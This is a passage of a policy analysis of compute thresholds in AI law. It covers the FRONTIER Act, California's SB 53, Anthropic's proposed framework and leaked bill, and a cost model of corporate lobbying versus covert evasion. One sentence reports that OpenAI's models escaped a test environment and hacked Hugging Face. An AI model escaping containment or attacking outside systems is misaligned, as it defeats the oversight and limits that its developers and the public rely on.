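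The draft would have suspended state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this could override several state laws, including all three frontier laws. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best federal framework so far but recommended against passing it as written. It wanted Congress to override fewer state laws and give federal officials somewhat stronger powers.

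In July, the sponsors published a revised version of the frontier rules as a separate bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported its introduction on 23 July. The table compares the June draft with the text of the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

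| Provision | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Lowest tier | Revenue above $50 million in the previous year | No size test |
| Large developers | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending |
| Very large developers | No such tier | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending |
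| State laws | Three-year suspension of laws on model development | No state duties on three subjects, with no end date |

Nobody seems to have fought over the compute threshold. The revision left it unchanged but completely changed the size tests. As in Illinois, the threshold counts fine-tuning and other later training as well as the original run.

In the lowest tier, every company that trains a model above the threshold has to publish a report when it releases the model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The June draft did not count companies with less than $50 million in yearly revenue as frontier developers. One of the bill's sponsors, Scott Franklin of Florida, said that it focuses only on the handful of companies building the most powerful models and spares start-ups, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen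 Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. That is true of the heavier duties, but a start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have to publish reports under the July bill, while it might have had no duties under the June draft.

Large developers must also write and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have followed it. They must register with the government and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Very large developers also need an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge at least once every six months whether their framework is good enough.

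The new size tests use three-year totals, which makes them look higher than they are. Spread evenly, the thresholds for large developers are about $17 million a year in revenue and $333 million a year in spending. A laboratory that earns $30 million a year and spends $500 million a year on AI would be a large developer under the federal bill, but California would put it in the lighter tier because its revenue is far below $500 million. A software company that earns $2 billion a year and spends $200 million a year on AI would be large in California but in the lowest federal tier.

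This narrows the gap that California's lawmakers left by testing only revenue, but the gap remains for laboratories with very little revenue. A company could spend $5 billion on training and stay in the lowest tier as long as its revenue over three years did not exceed $50 million. A laboratory that keeps its best models for its own research might stay in that tier for some time. The bill's sponsors could have closed the gap by requiring either condition instead of both.

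### Penalties and emergency orders

A developer that breaks the reporting or audit rules could pay up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A failure that lasts 30 days could cost $30 million, against $1 million in California. The penalty would still take roughly 600 days to match the European maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The Justice Department would bring the cases, and state attorneys general could also sue if they had signed up to receive the companies' reports. States would lose their own rules but could help enforce the federal ones.

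The penalties for failing to register are much smaller. A large developer that trains or uses a frontier model without filing the required statement, or files one with false information, would pay $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is very little for a company with $1 billion to spend on AI, although such a company would usually also be breaking the reporting rules.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", a power OpenAI did not want CAISI to have. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. After offering the company a hearing and making a written finding, the Secretary could issue a final order for 90 days and renew it if the danger continued. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

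Compute matters less to this power than to the rest of the bill. The Secretary has authority only over models above 10^26 operations, and must also show that a model is dangerous. The threshold therefore works as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommended. The bill does not include the compulsory federal testing before release that OpenAI proposed. The Secretary would depend on the companies' own reports, on incidents and on the verifiers, who must refer a model to the Secretary within 72 hours of concluding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

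### A threshold that can only go up

The bill's update clause favours developers. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary would appoint, "may by regulation increase" the compute threshold and the size tests, but would have no power under the clause to lower them. Anthropic asked for the same restriction in California in 2024, but the legislature rejected it.

The ban on lowering thresholds can conflict with the criteria that follow it. The Under Secretary is supposed to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking into account improvements in algorithms and hardware. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could do in 2028 what took 2 × 10^26 in 2026, the criteria would call for a lower threshold, but the ban would prevent it. Inflation and cheaper hardware justify raising the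 financial thresholds from time to time, but that reasoning doesn't apply to thresholds measured in operations.

Under this procedure, a developer that wanted a higher threshold would have to convince one official, who must invite public comment and give reasons. The official has to consider an increase every two years anyway. Anyone who wanted a lower threshold would need an act of Congress. An increase would be easier to obtain in Washington than in Brussels, where the Parliament or the Council can block it, or in Sacramento, where it takes a new law.

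Preemption would add to the effect. The bill forbids states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. The preemption is much narrower than in the June draft. States could still pass laws to protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and apply general laws that don't single out developers. California could probably keep its whistleblower protections, since they fall outside the three subjects.

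But the ban on state rules has no compute threshold. It defines a developer as anyone who builds or trains an AI model of any size, for their own or others' use. The federal bill would impose no duties for a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and no state could require its developer to report on catastrophic risks. If the Under Secretary later raised the threshold to 10^27, the federal duties would also end for a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and the states could not restore them. If lobbying raised the federal threshold, the change would apply in all 50 states at once, with no end date, whereas the June draft would have let the states resume regulating after three years.

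The word "new" might soften this, because a state could argue that a law already in force, such as SB 53, imposes no new obligations and would survive. The sponsor's summary plainly means the opposite, but judges give more weight to a statute's words than to a summary of them. Companies that want certainty would have to wait for a court to decide.

Several factors could explain the narrowing of preemption between June and July. LawAI had recommended it, and OpenAI's blueprint proposed roughly the same scope. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who joined the July bill, thanked researchers, experts and civil society groups for improving it and did not mention companies. The change also made the bill easier for Democrats to support. No letter in this case matches the text as closely as Anthropic's matched SB 1047, so saying which factor mattered most would be a guess.

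### Where the bill stands

The bill, now numbered H.R. 9925, began with five cosponsors besides Obernolte, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It has not become law. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. That month, Chris Lehane of OpenAI appeared at an industry conference with Obernolte and another House member. This shows that the company had access to the bill's author, though Obernolte had already published his text by then.

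On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed both houses by then. The president is another obstacle. On the day Trahan released her summary, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026), although earlier in the month he had said that he didn't mind guardrails.

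### Testing and export controls in place of a statute

Without a statute, the executive branch has improvised a voluntary approach. At about the time of OpenAI's blueprint, Trump signed an executive order on AI security that called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order says that it creates no licensing requirement. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. The refusal makes it hard for outsiders to check which models the framework covers or what the tests find.

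The government soon went beyond requests. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October the national security law website Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Congress wrote export controls to keep technology from foreign adversaries, not to decide which AI models Americans may use.

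For a developer, this is in some ways worse than a compute threshold. Under a threshold, a company can calculate its training compute in advance and know what duties will follow. Anthropic had already released its models when the government intervened. A week later, LawAI wrote that the "Fable incident", which it named after one of Anthropic's models, proved that the country needed a transparent and legally sound way to deal with such risks.

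The FRONTIER Act appears to respond to this episode. It would make the Secretary's emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could go to court to block any other restriction imposed for that reason. Under the bill, Anthropic might still have had to withdraw the models. The June withdrawal lasted 19 days, within the 45 days of a provisional order, and courts could not review such an order before it became final unless the company challenged the law itself as unconstitutional. Anthropic would, however, have received a statement of reasons and could have asked for a hearing, and Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days. The government could also give another reason for a restriction, such as the risk of foreign access, and argue that the clause did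 not apply.

Some executives called more loudly for binding rules in the following months. OpenAI's blueprint was not a reaction to the withdrawal, which came ten days later. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In November, he outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would provide for outside testing and let the government block risky training. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, called that plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest companies were asking for rules that would suit them.

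## Why do some now want the threshold lower?

Nearly every company that had asked for a different compute threshold wanted a higher one. In June 2026, however, Anthropic asked for a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and by October its draft of a federal bill was circulating in Congress. The disagreement arises partly because a fixed threshold becomes outdated in two ways. Developers keep buying more chips, so more models cross the threshold, including some that are far from the best, and people who worry about this tend to want it raised. Those who want it lowered tend to worry that training methods keep improving, which lets a developer build a more capable model without reaching the threshold.

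### More models above the threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. They projected the total computing power available for AI and divided it among models of different sizes, without predicting what each company would train.

For the total, they had two estimates of yearly growth. Past training runs suggested 6.3 times a year, and an analysis of chip production and data centre construction suggested 3.4. They gave the second estimate three times the weight of the first:

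(6.3 + 3 × 3.4) ÷ 4 ≈ 4.1 times a year

They assumed that 40% of this computing would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to research experiments and running finished models. They divided the training share among models using the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when most computation went into the largest models. In 2023, about 90% went into models that used at least a tenth as much computation as the biggest, Google's Gemini Ultra. They also expected more companies to train at the largest scale, as xAI and Mistral had begun to do.

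| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The number of models above each threshold also grows faster every year. The European Commission's current staff will have to supervise perhaps five times as many models with systemic risk as in 2025, unless the Commission hires many more people or raises the threshold, as France and Germany want.

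The forecast counts models rather than companies, so a developer that releases several large models a year adds several to the total. It also includes some Chinese models that will never go on sale in Europe and so would not fall under the law. However, the underlying database lists only notable models, such as widely cited or very expensive ones, so the true count could be higher.

Kumar and Manning also tried setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with no strong upward trend, so a regulator could plan its staffing around it. But the rule would release models from regulation for reasons unrelated to their safety. If one company finished a run of 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 10^26, and a model trained with 5 × 10^25 would no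 longer be covered. Developers planning a run would also have to guess how much compute their competitors were about to use.

### More capability below it

When European legislators set the threshold at 10^25, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of the compute used to train a model, according to a post Epoch AI wrote with members of Google DeepMind's policy staff. Total compute was therefore a fair guide to what a model could do. Developers have since put much more work into reasoning training, a later stage in which a model practises on problems and learns from feedback on its answers.

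Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably built on GPT-4o with additional training that used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. Epoch AI thinks the same amount of extra pre-training would have made almost no difference. Some of the gain came from o1 using more compute to answer each question, which training thresholds don't count.

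DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows how far below the thresholds this can happen. Before reasoning training it scored 10% on a 2024 mathematics competition for American school students, and afterwards it scored 71%. The extra training took about a fifth as much compute as the base model, DeepSeek's V3, which needed roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Together that makes

3.3 × 10^24 × 1.2 ≈ 4 × 10^24 FLOP

or less than half the European threshold and a twenty-fifth of the American one.

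Distillation is another way to reduce training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the model it imitated and used 3% of the compute. If that ratio held for a model trained with 10^26 operations, which is far from certain, the copy would need only 3 × 10^24. Somebody still has to train the original, so distillation is most useful for avoiding a threshold when a company copies another developer's model.

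Epoch AI thinks compute thresholds still have some use, since auditors can check compute after training and the most capable models will probably still come from the companies that spend the most. However, it doubts that changing the number from time to time will be enough. Legislators could lower the threshold to match if pre-training alone were getting more efficient, but a FLOP used for reasoning training now adds more capability than a FLOP used for pre-training, and nobody knows how much more.

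Part of this problem may shrink. Epoch AI reports that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. That pace couldn't last long, because a stage that uses 10% as much compute as pre-training matches it after one tenfold increase. Once it does, models should start crossing the thresholds again under any law that counts later training, as California's does.

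Yet most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than the American threshold of 10^26 operations to train. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed this on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms and added that outsiders had usually overestimated Claude's training compute. This weakens forecasts like Kumar and Manning's, because researchers have to estimate the compute of most commercial models.

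*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the low figures include reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training, so the counting rules don't explain why they are low. The poster was alarmed because many plans for an international agreement on AI rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Another user replied that Kaplan wrote "most", and that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, might well have used more than 10^26.

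That qualification matters in California, where a company becomes a frontier developer once it trains, or starts to train, a single model above the threshold. Anthropic could therefore still be covered as a company. But the duty to publish a report before release applies only to frontier models, so it would not cover a Claude model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, however capable the model was.

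Kaplan's post was mainly about a different measure, pre-training loss, which records how badly a model predicts text. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories agree on common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they could monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects better pre-training methods, since a more efficient run reaches a lower loss with the same compute. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning at all, because developers measure it before that stage begins. A law based on loss would therefore have the same weakness with reasoning models that Epoch AI found in compute thresholds. Kaplan described loss as a useful research tool that had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

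### What a delayed update is worth

A developer that trains efficiently enough to build a leading model with 8 × 10^25 operations stays below California's threshold without lobbying against it or evading it. The developer no longer needs legislators to raise the threshold, but it may want to stop them from lowering it.

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of *g* every year. The threshold stays at 10^26, but after *t* years it covers only models as capable as those that would originally have needed

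10^26 × *g*^*t* FLOP

If *g* = 3, an illustrative value, two years of inaction have the same effect as an amendment that raises the threshold to 9 × 10^26. Passing such an amendment would require finding a sponsor, defending the number in public and winning a majority, while inaction is the default for legislatures.

This overstates the benefit to companies at the frontier, which usually use better methods to build stronger models rather than to rebuild last year's model with less compute. Many of these companies will cross the threshold anyway. Delay helps a company most when it is a year or two behind the leaders, or wants to sell a small model that does what a large one used to do.

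Some evidence suggests that companies value control over updates. Opponents of SB 53 got the California State Assembly to replace the Attorney General's power over the definitions with yearly recommendations. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department accepted comments on the definitions until 1 June 2026 and may publish them under the senders' names. Those comments could show which companies wanted a lower threshold and which wanted it unchanged, though later private conversations with legislators would be harder to trace.

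The law also limits what the department is likely to recommend, because the department should favour definitions that developers can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. Nobody can run a capability test on a model before it is trained, so a lower compute figure would be easier to justify than a switch to benchmarks. The department must also align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes. If Congress adopted 10^26, California would have a reason to keep the same number even without preemption.

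Some supporters of updating the threshold don't want it lowered. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, written from a free-market point of view, argues that SB 53's value depends partly on updating the definition of "frontier" as more companies develop such capabilities. That would probably mean raising the threshold so that the law keeps covering only a few leading companies. The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

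California may be moving the other way. On 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout training and release, and a power to order emergency shutdowns. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, that would include companies far below any compute threshold, though a bill would probably need to exempt some of them. The next day Trahan presented her update of the FRONTIER Act, which *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described as setting a "federal floor". A floor normally lets states be stricter. If the final text works that way, California could lower its own threshold after the Act passes, which the Act's July version was meant to prevent.

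### Anthropic's proposal

In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering only developers that develop models taking more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Because either amount is enough, the second condition would cover laboratories that spend heavily but earn little, which California leaves in its lighter tier. The framework is more lenient towards companies that earn their money outside AI, because it counts only AI revenue, whereas California counts all revenue of a company and its affiliates. A bank or retailer that trained one large model for its own use might be a large frontier developer in California but have no duties under the framework.

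Anthropic has changed its position on both the threshold and the duties since its letters on SB 1047. It now wants developers to have to publish risk reports at least every six months, and independent evaluators to review those reports. Fines would rise with worldwide revenue. The government would also be able to block or deter the release of dangerous models. Anthropic's options for this range from direct orders by an agency to lawsuits that a court would have to approve.

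Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarizes these proposals, attributes the change to what the company's models can now do. Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, and the company decided that transparency was no longer enough. It gave less explanation for choosing 10^25, saying only that its thresholds reflect the compute currently needed to train potentially dangerous models. Kaplan's disclosure six months later suggests a more concrete reason, since a threshold of 10^26 would have missed most of the models Anthropic released that year.

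Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would only buy time. If methods improve threefold a year, a tenfold reduction makes up for

log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

of progress, and it would still miss R1-Zero. Anthropic acknowledged that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and suggested that legislators might later add a threshold based on capabilities. Until then it wanted an agency to review the criteria at least once a year. For a law meant to last, that review matters more than the choice between 10^25 and 10^26.

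### One training run under four definitions

Suppose a company has $2 billion a year in AI revenue and spends $5 billion a year on AI research. Its largest training run used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model.

| Rule | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumed to have systemic risk; the developer may contest this |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Not a frontier model, so no duties |
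| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | More than 10^26 operations | Not covered |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 FLOP, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Covered |

Under California's limit, the company could use another 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, over one and a half times the compute of the original run, and the model would still not count as a frontier model. That leaves room for large improvements, given how much o1 gained from less than a tenth of its base model's compute.

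Suppose a start-up with $40 million a year in revenue and $300 million in research spending trains the same model. The EU's presumption still applies, because it doesn't depend on the developer's size. The start-up has no duties under the other three definitions. If it later trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, it falls into the lighter tier in California and the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act, but Anthropic's framework still exempts it. So Anthropic's framework, despite its lower compute threshold, is more lenient toward a small company than the laws with the higher threshold.

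### The leaked bill

*Politico* published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October 2026. The company had shared it with a few congressional offices, and Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, later said it put the framework's ideas into legislative language. Both people who wanted less regulation and people who wanted more attacked the bill.

David Sacks objected to the compute threshold in a post on 17 October, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduced in part. He asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

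He has a point if compute is the only test. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the computing for 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, which plenty of start-ups can raise, and Kumar and Manning expect well over a hundred models above that level by the end of 2028. But if the draft kept the framework's size test along with its threshold, it would cover a start-up only once the company earned $500 million a year from AI or spent $1 billion a year on research. Some will eventually reach that size, but few people would still call them start-ups. Anthropic also wanted to adjust the revenue figure for inflation, so that rising prices alone would not bring more companies under the rules.

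Safety advocates objected mainly to how the draft would regulate covered companies, rather than to its threshold. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Outside evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves as qualified. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that they would compete to sell developers "the least bothersome audits available". The draft would override state laws, but the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so Congress would have to pass another statute every time the rules needed strengthening.

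The provisions on dangerous models caused the most anger. To stop a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court and make its own detailed case, and the judge would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluators'. The court would also have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047 as Encode Justice, noticed that the draft did not require courts to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He thought such an order would probably be harder to get than under existing law, partly because the draft would also bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks.

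TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that the level of harm that would justify blocking a model was more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. People on both sides complained about a "threshold" in the same week, but Sacks meant the compute threshold that decides who is covered, while the safety advocates meant the level of harm at which the government may act.

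Hashim credited the draft for its rules on security, escaped models and automated AI research, which he preferred to those in the FRONTIER Act. He suspected that Anthropic was protecting itself from an administration that had already forced it to withdraw models. That seems plausible and would explain why the draft is fairly broad about whom it covers but so restrictive about what the government can do to them.

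Anthropic conceded some of these points within days. Cimino admitted that the language on preemption was "not precise enough", and the company promised to revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). He wanted it to be clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate whether a laboratory is able to shut down its models. He defended going through a court as protection against abuse but agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said that the level of harm came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it. He did not answer Sacks's complaint about 10^25.

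Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, disputed Cimino's comparison of blocking a model to urgent action on workplace safety or dangerous chemicals. He replied that the harm in those cases is ordinary and can be weighed against the benefits, while a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo. The government should therefore be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders work roughly this way. Cimino is right that officials could abuse such a power, but a strict time limit deals with much of that danger without requiring the government to win a lawsuit during an emergency.

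Amodei's November plan went further than the draft because it would let the government block risky training, and so act before a dangerous model is finished. This moved him towards the safety advocates on government powers, but he made no concession to Sacks on scope.

### Do strict rules protect the largest companies?

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture rests on a familiar economic argument. Much of the cost of complying with a safety law is fixed, because a company needs a security programme, a risk report and an outside evaluator however many customers it has. If these cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 40% for one that earns $50 million. A large developer could therefore welcome such a law because it hurts rivals, whatever the developer thinks about safety.

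A size test removes most of that advantage by exempting the company with $50 million. It helps less once a company has just passed the revenue limit. At $500 million in AI revenue, the same $20 million is 4%, which is affordable but still forty times the burden on the larger company. Because the duties all begin at the limit, a growing developer also has a reason to stay just below it for a year or to sell itself to a company that already complies. Legislators could reduce this problem by phasing in the duties as revenue grows. Raising the compute threshold would not help, since a company of that size can easily afford a run above 10^26.

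Large companies might also gain from a strict rule because they already do most of what it requires, as Anthropic did with SB 53. Their commercial advantage would come from making competitors take precautions, which is the purpose of a safety law.

The proposal to lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 does not fit well with the charge that Anthropic wants to burden its rivals and spare itself. Most of Anthropic's own new models lie below 10^26, so the change could bring them under the rules. Anthropic is also far too large to qualify for the size exemption it proposed, having gone public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim and colleagues. The leaked draft's provisions on evaluators and court orders give better grounds for suspicion, since Anthropic's interests there coincide with those of the other large developers. Changing the compute threshold would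 make no difference to those provisions.

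## Is lobbying cheaper than covert evasion?

For most companies that train models above a compute threshold, lobbying is probably cheaper than covert evasion. In the American states, evasion is expensive almost entirely because of what a company could lose besides the fine if the regulator found out. Nobody knows how large that loss would be.

### Three costs

Let *C* be the cost of complying with a rule, including the staff, tests, paperwork and delays it brings. A company that lobbies spends *L* and has a chance *q* of getting rid of the rule. If it fails, it complies, so on average it pays

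cost of lobbying = *L* + (1 − *q*)*C*

A company that evades the rule spends *T* on the technical work and secrecy this requires. With probability *p* the regulator finds out. The company then pays a fine *F* and suffers a collateral loss *R*, which covers contracts, investors, staff and political trust. On average it pays

cost of evading = *T* + *p*(*F* + *R*)

Suppose that *C* = 20, *L* = 5, *q* = 0.3, *T* = 10, *F* = 1, *R* = 1,000 and *p* = 5%, with all amounts in millions of dollars. Only the fine comes from a real law, since $1 million is California's maximum per violation. The rest are assumptions. They give

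complying: 20

lobbying: 5 + 0.7 × 20 = 19

evading: 10 + 0.05 × 1,001 ≈ 60

Evasion costs about three times as much as lobbying, but lobbying is only slightly cheaper than complying. Lobbying is cheaper than complying when *L* is less than *qC*, so in this example the company needs a better than 25% chance of success. The next table shows the results of changing one or two assumptions at a time.

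| Assumption changed | Complying | Lobbying | Evading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 19 | 60 |
| No collateral loss | 20 | 19 | 10 |
| 0.5% chance of detection | 20 | 19 | 15 |
| 10% chance that lobbying succeeds | 20 | 23 | 60 |
| Fine of 600, no collateral loss | 20 | 19 | 40 |
| Compliance costs only 2 | 2 | 6.4 | 60 |

### How much could a company lose besides the fine?

Without the collateral loss, evasion costs about $10 million, roughly half as much as lobbying. The fine adds only $50,000 to the average cost, because the company has a 5% chance of paying $1 million. Even the $10 million maximum that California's legislators removed from SB 53 would have added only $500,000. A company that cared only about the fine would therefore evade.

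With the collateral loss included, evasion becomes cheaper than lobbying only if the chance of detection falls below

(19 − 10) ÷ 1,001 ≈ 0.9%

If the chance of detection stays at 5%, lobbying remains cheaper as long as the collateral loss is at least $179 million. That is less than a fifth of the assumed figure, so the result holds even if that figure is well above the true loss.

Europe is different because its fines are much larger, up to €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. Treating euros as dollars, the fine alone would give evasion an expected cost of about $40 million, twice the cost of complying. This assumes the Commission would impose the maximum, which it may not do for a first offence.

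A 5% chance of detection may sound low or high depending on how many people have to keep the secret. If 50 employees know about the evasion, and each has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 4.9%

Real employees don't decide independently whether to report a violation, since one person's doubts can encourage a colleague to speak up. California's SB 53 also tries to make reporting easier. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it protects employees responsible for handling safety risks if they tell the Attorney General about a violation of the law's disclosure rules. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that lies to hide one violation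 may commit a second.

The collateral loss is harder to estimate. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a critical study of the industry's political spending, put the value of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each in September. A loss of $1 billion would be 0.1% of such a company's value. If news of the evasion permanently reduced that value by 1%, the company would lose $10 billion, and the average cost of evading would be about $510 million.

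But there seems to be no study of how investors, customers or employees would react if an AI developer had secretly evaded a threshold. Anthropic's recent dispute with the Pentagon offers only a rough comparison. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that the company spent early 2026 in a dispute over acceptable uses of its models in classified work, while officials accused it of being "woke". The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shows that a developer can lose the government's trust without hiding anything. Yet the company's valuation was close to $1 trillion by September, so losing the trust of one powerful customer did not deter investors.

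OpenAI's valuation was still close to $1 trillion two months after its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. That may mean investors forgive safety failures, but a private company's valuation often dates from its last funding round, so it may not reflect the incident. Deliberate deception would probably do more damage than an accident, though how much more is a guess, because it would give customers and regulators a reason to doubt everything else the company had told them.

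Small companies have less to lose. If a start-up is worth $100 million, its collateral loss can't exceed that, and evasion costs it at most

10 + 0.05 × 101 ≈ 15

which is less than the cost of lobbying. Few such companies could afford a run of 10^26 operations, but many more could afford one of 10^25, so the problem is more likely to arise under the European threshold. Europe's lower maximum fine for small companies, €15 million, wouldn't change the result.

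### What happens if lobbying fails?

The formula for lobbying assumes that a company complies if its lobbying fails. A company that cares only about cost will comply only if that is cheaper than evading, in which case it had no reason to evade in the first place. Otherwise, the company has spent its lobbying budget and has as much reason to evade as before.

Suppose compliance costs $70 million and the other figures stay the same. Lobbying then costs an average of $54 million (5 + 0.7 × 70), which is less than the $60 million for evasion, so the company lobbies. If lobbying fails, as it does seven times in ten, the company evades on cost alone, because evasion is still $10 million cheaper than compliance. Lobbying therefore prevents evasion only in the three cases in ten where it succeeds.

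Lobbying can be cheaper than evasion without being the reason companies comply. In the original example, compliance costs 20 and evasion costs 60, so a company that had never considered lobbying would still obey the rule.

Cheap evasion can also discourage lobbying. A company that expects no collateral loss can evade for about 10, so a 30% chance of removing the rule and saving that cost is worth only about 3 to it. Lobbying would cost 5, so the company has no financial reason to lobby. Hirschman observed that easy exit weakens voice, and covert evasion is a hidden form of exit.

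Lobbying can also make evasion cheaper. Opponents of SB 53 won amendments that removed the independent audits planned for 2030 and the whistleblower protections for contractors. Companies had ordinary reasons for wanting both changes, such as cost and confidentiality. But if the audits had raised the chance of detection from 5% to 10%, they would have raised the average cost of evasion from 60 to about 110.

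### What companies spend on lobbying

The assumed cost of lobbying is $5 million. By comparison, Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia reported spending about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, around half of it in 2026.

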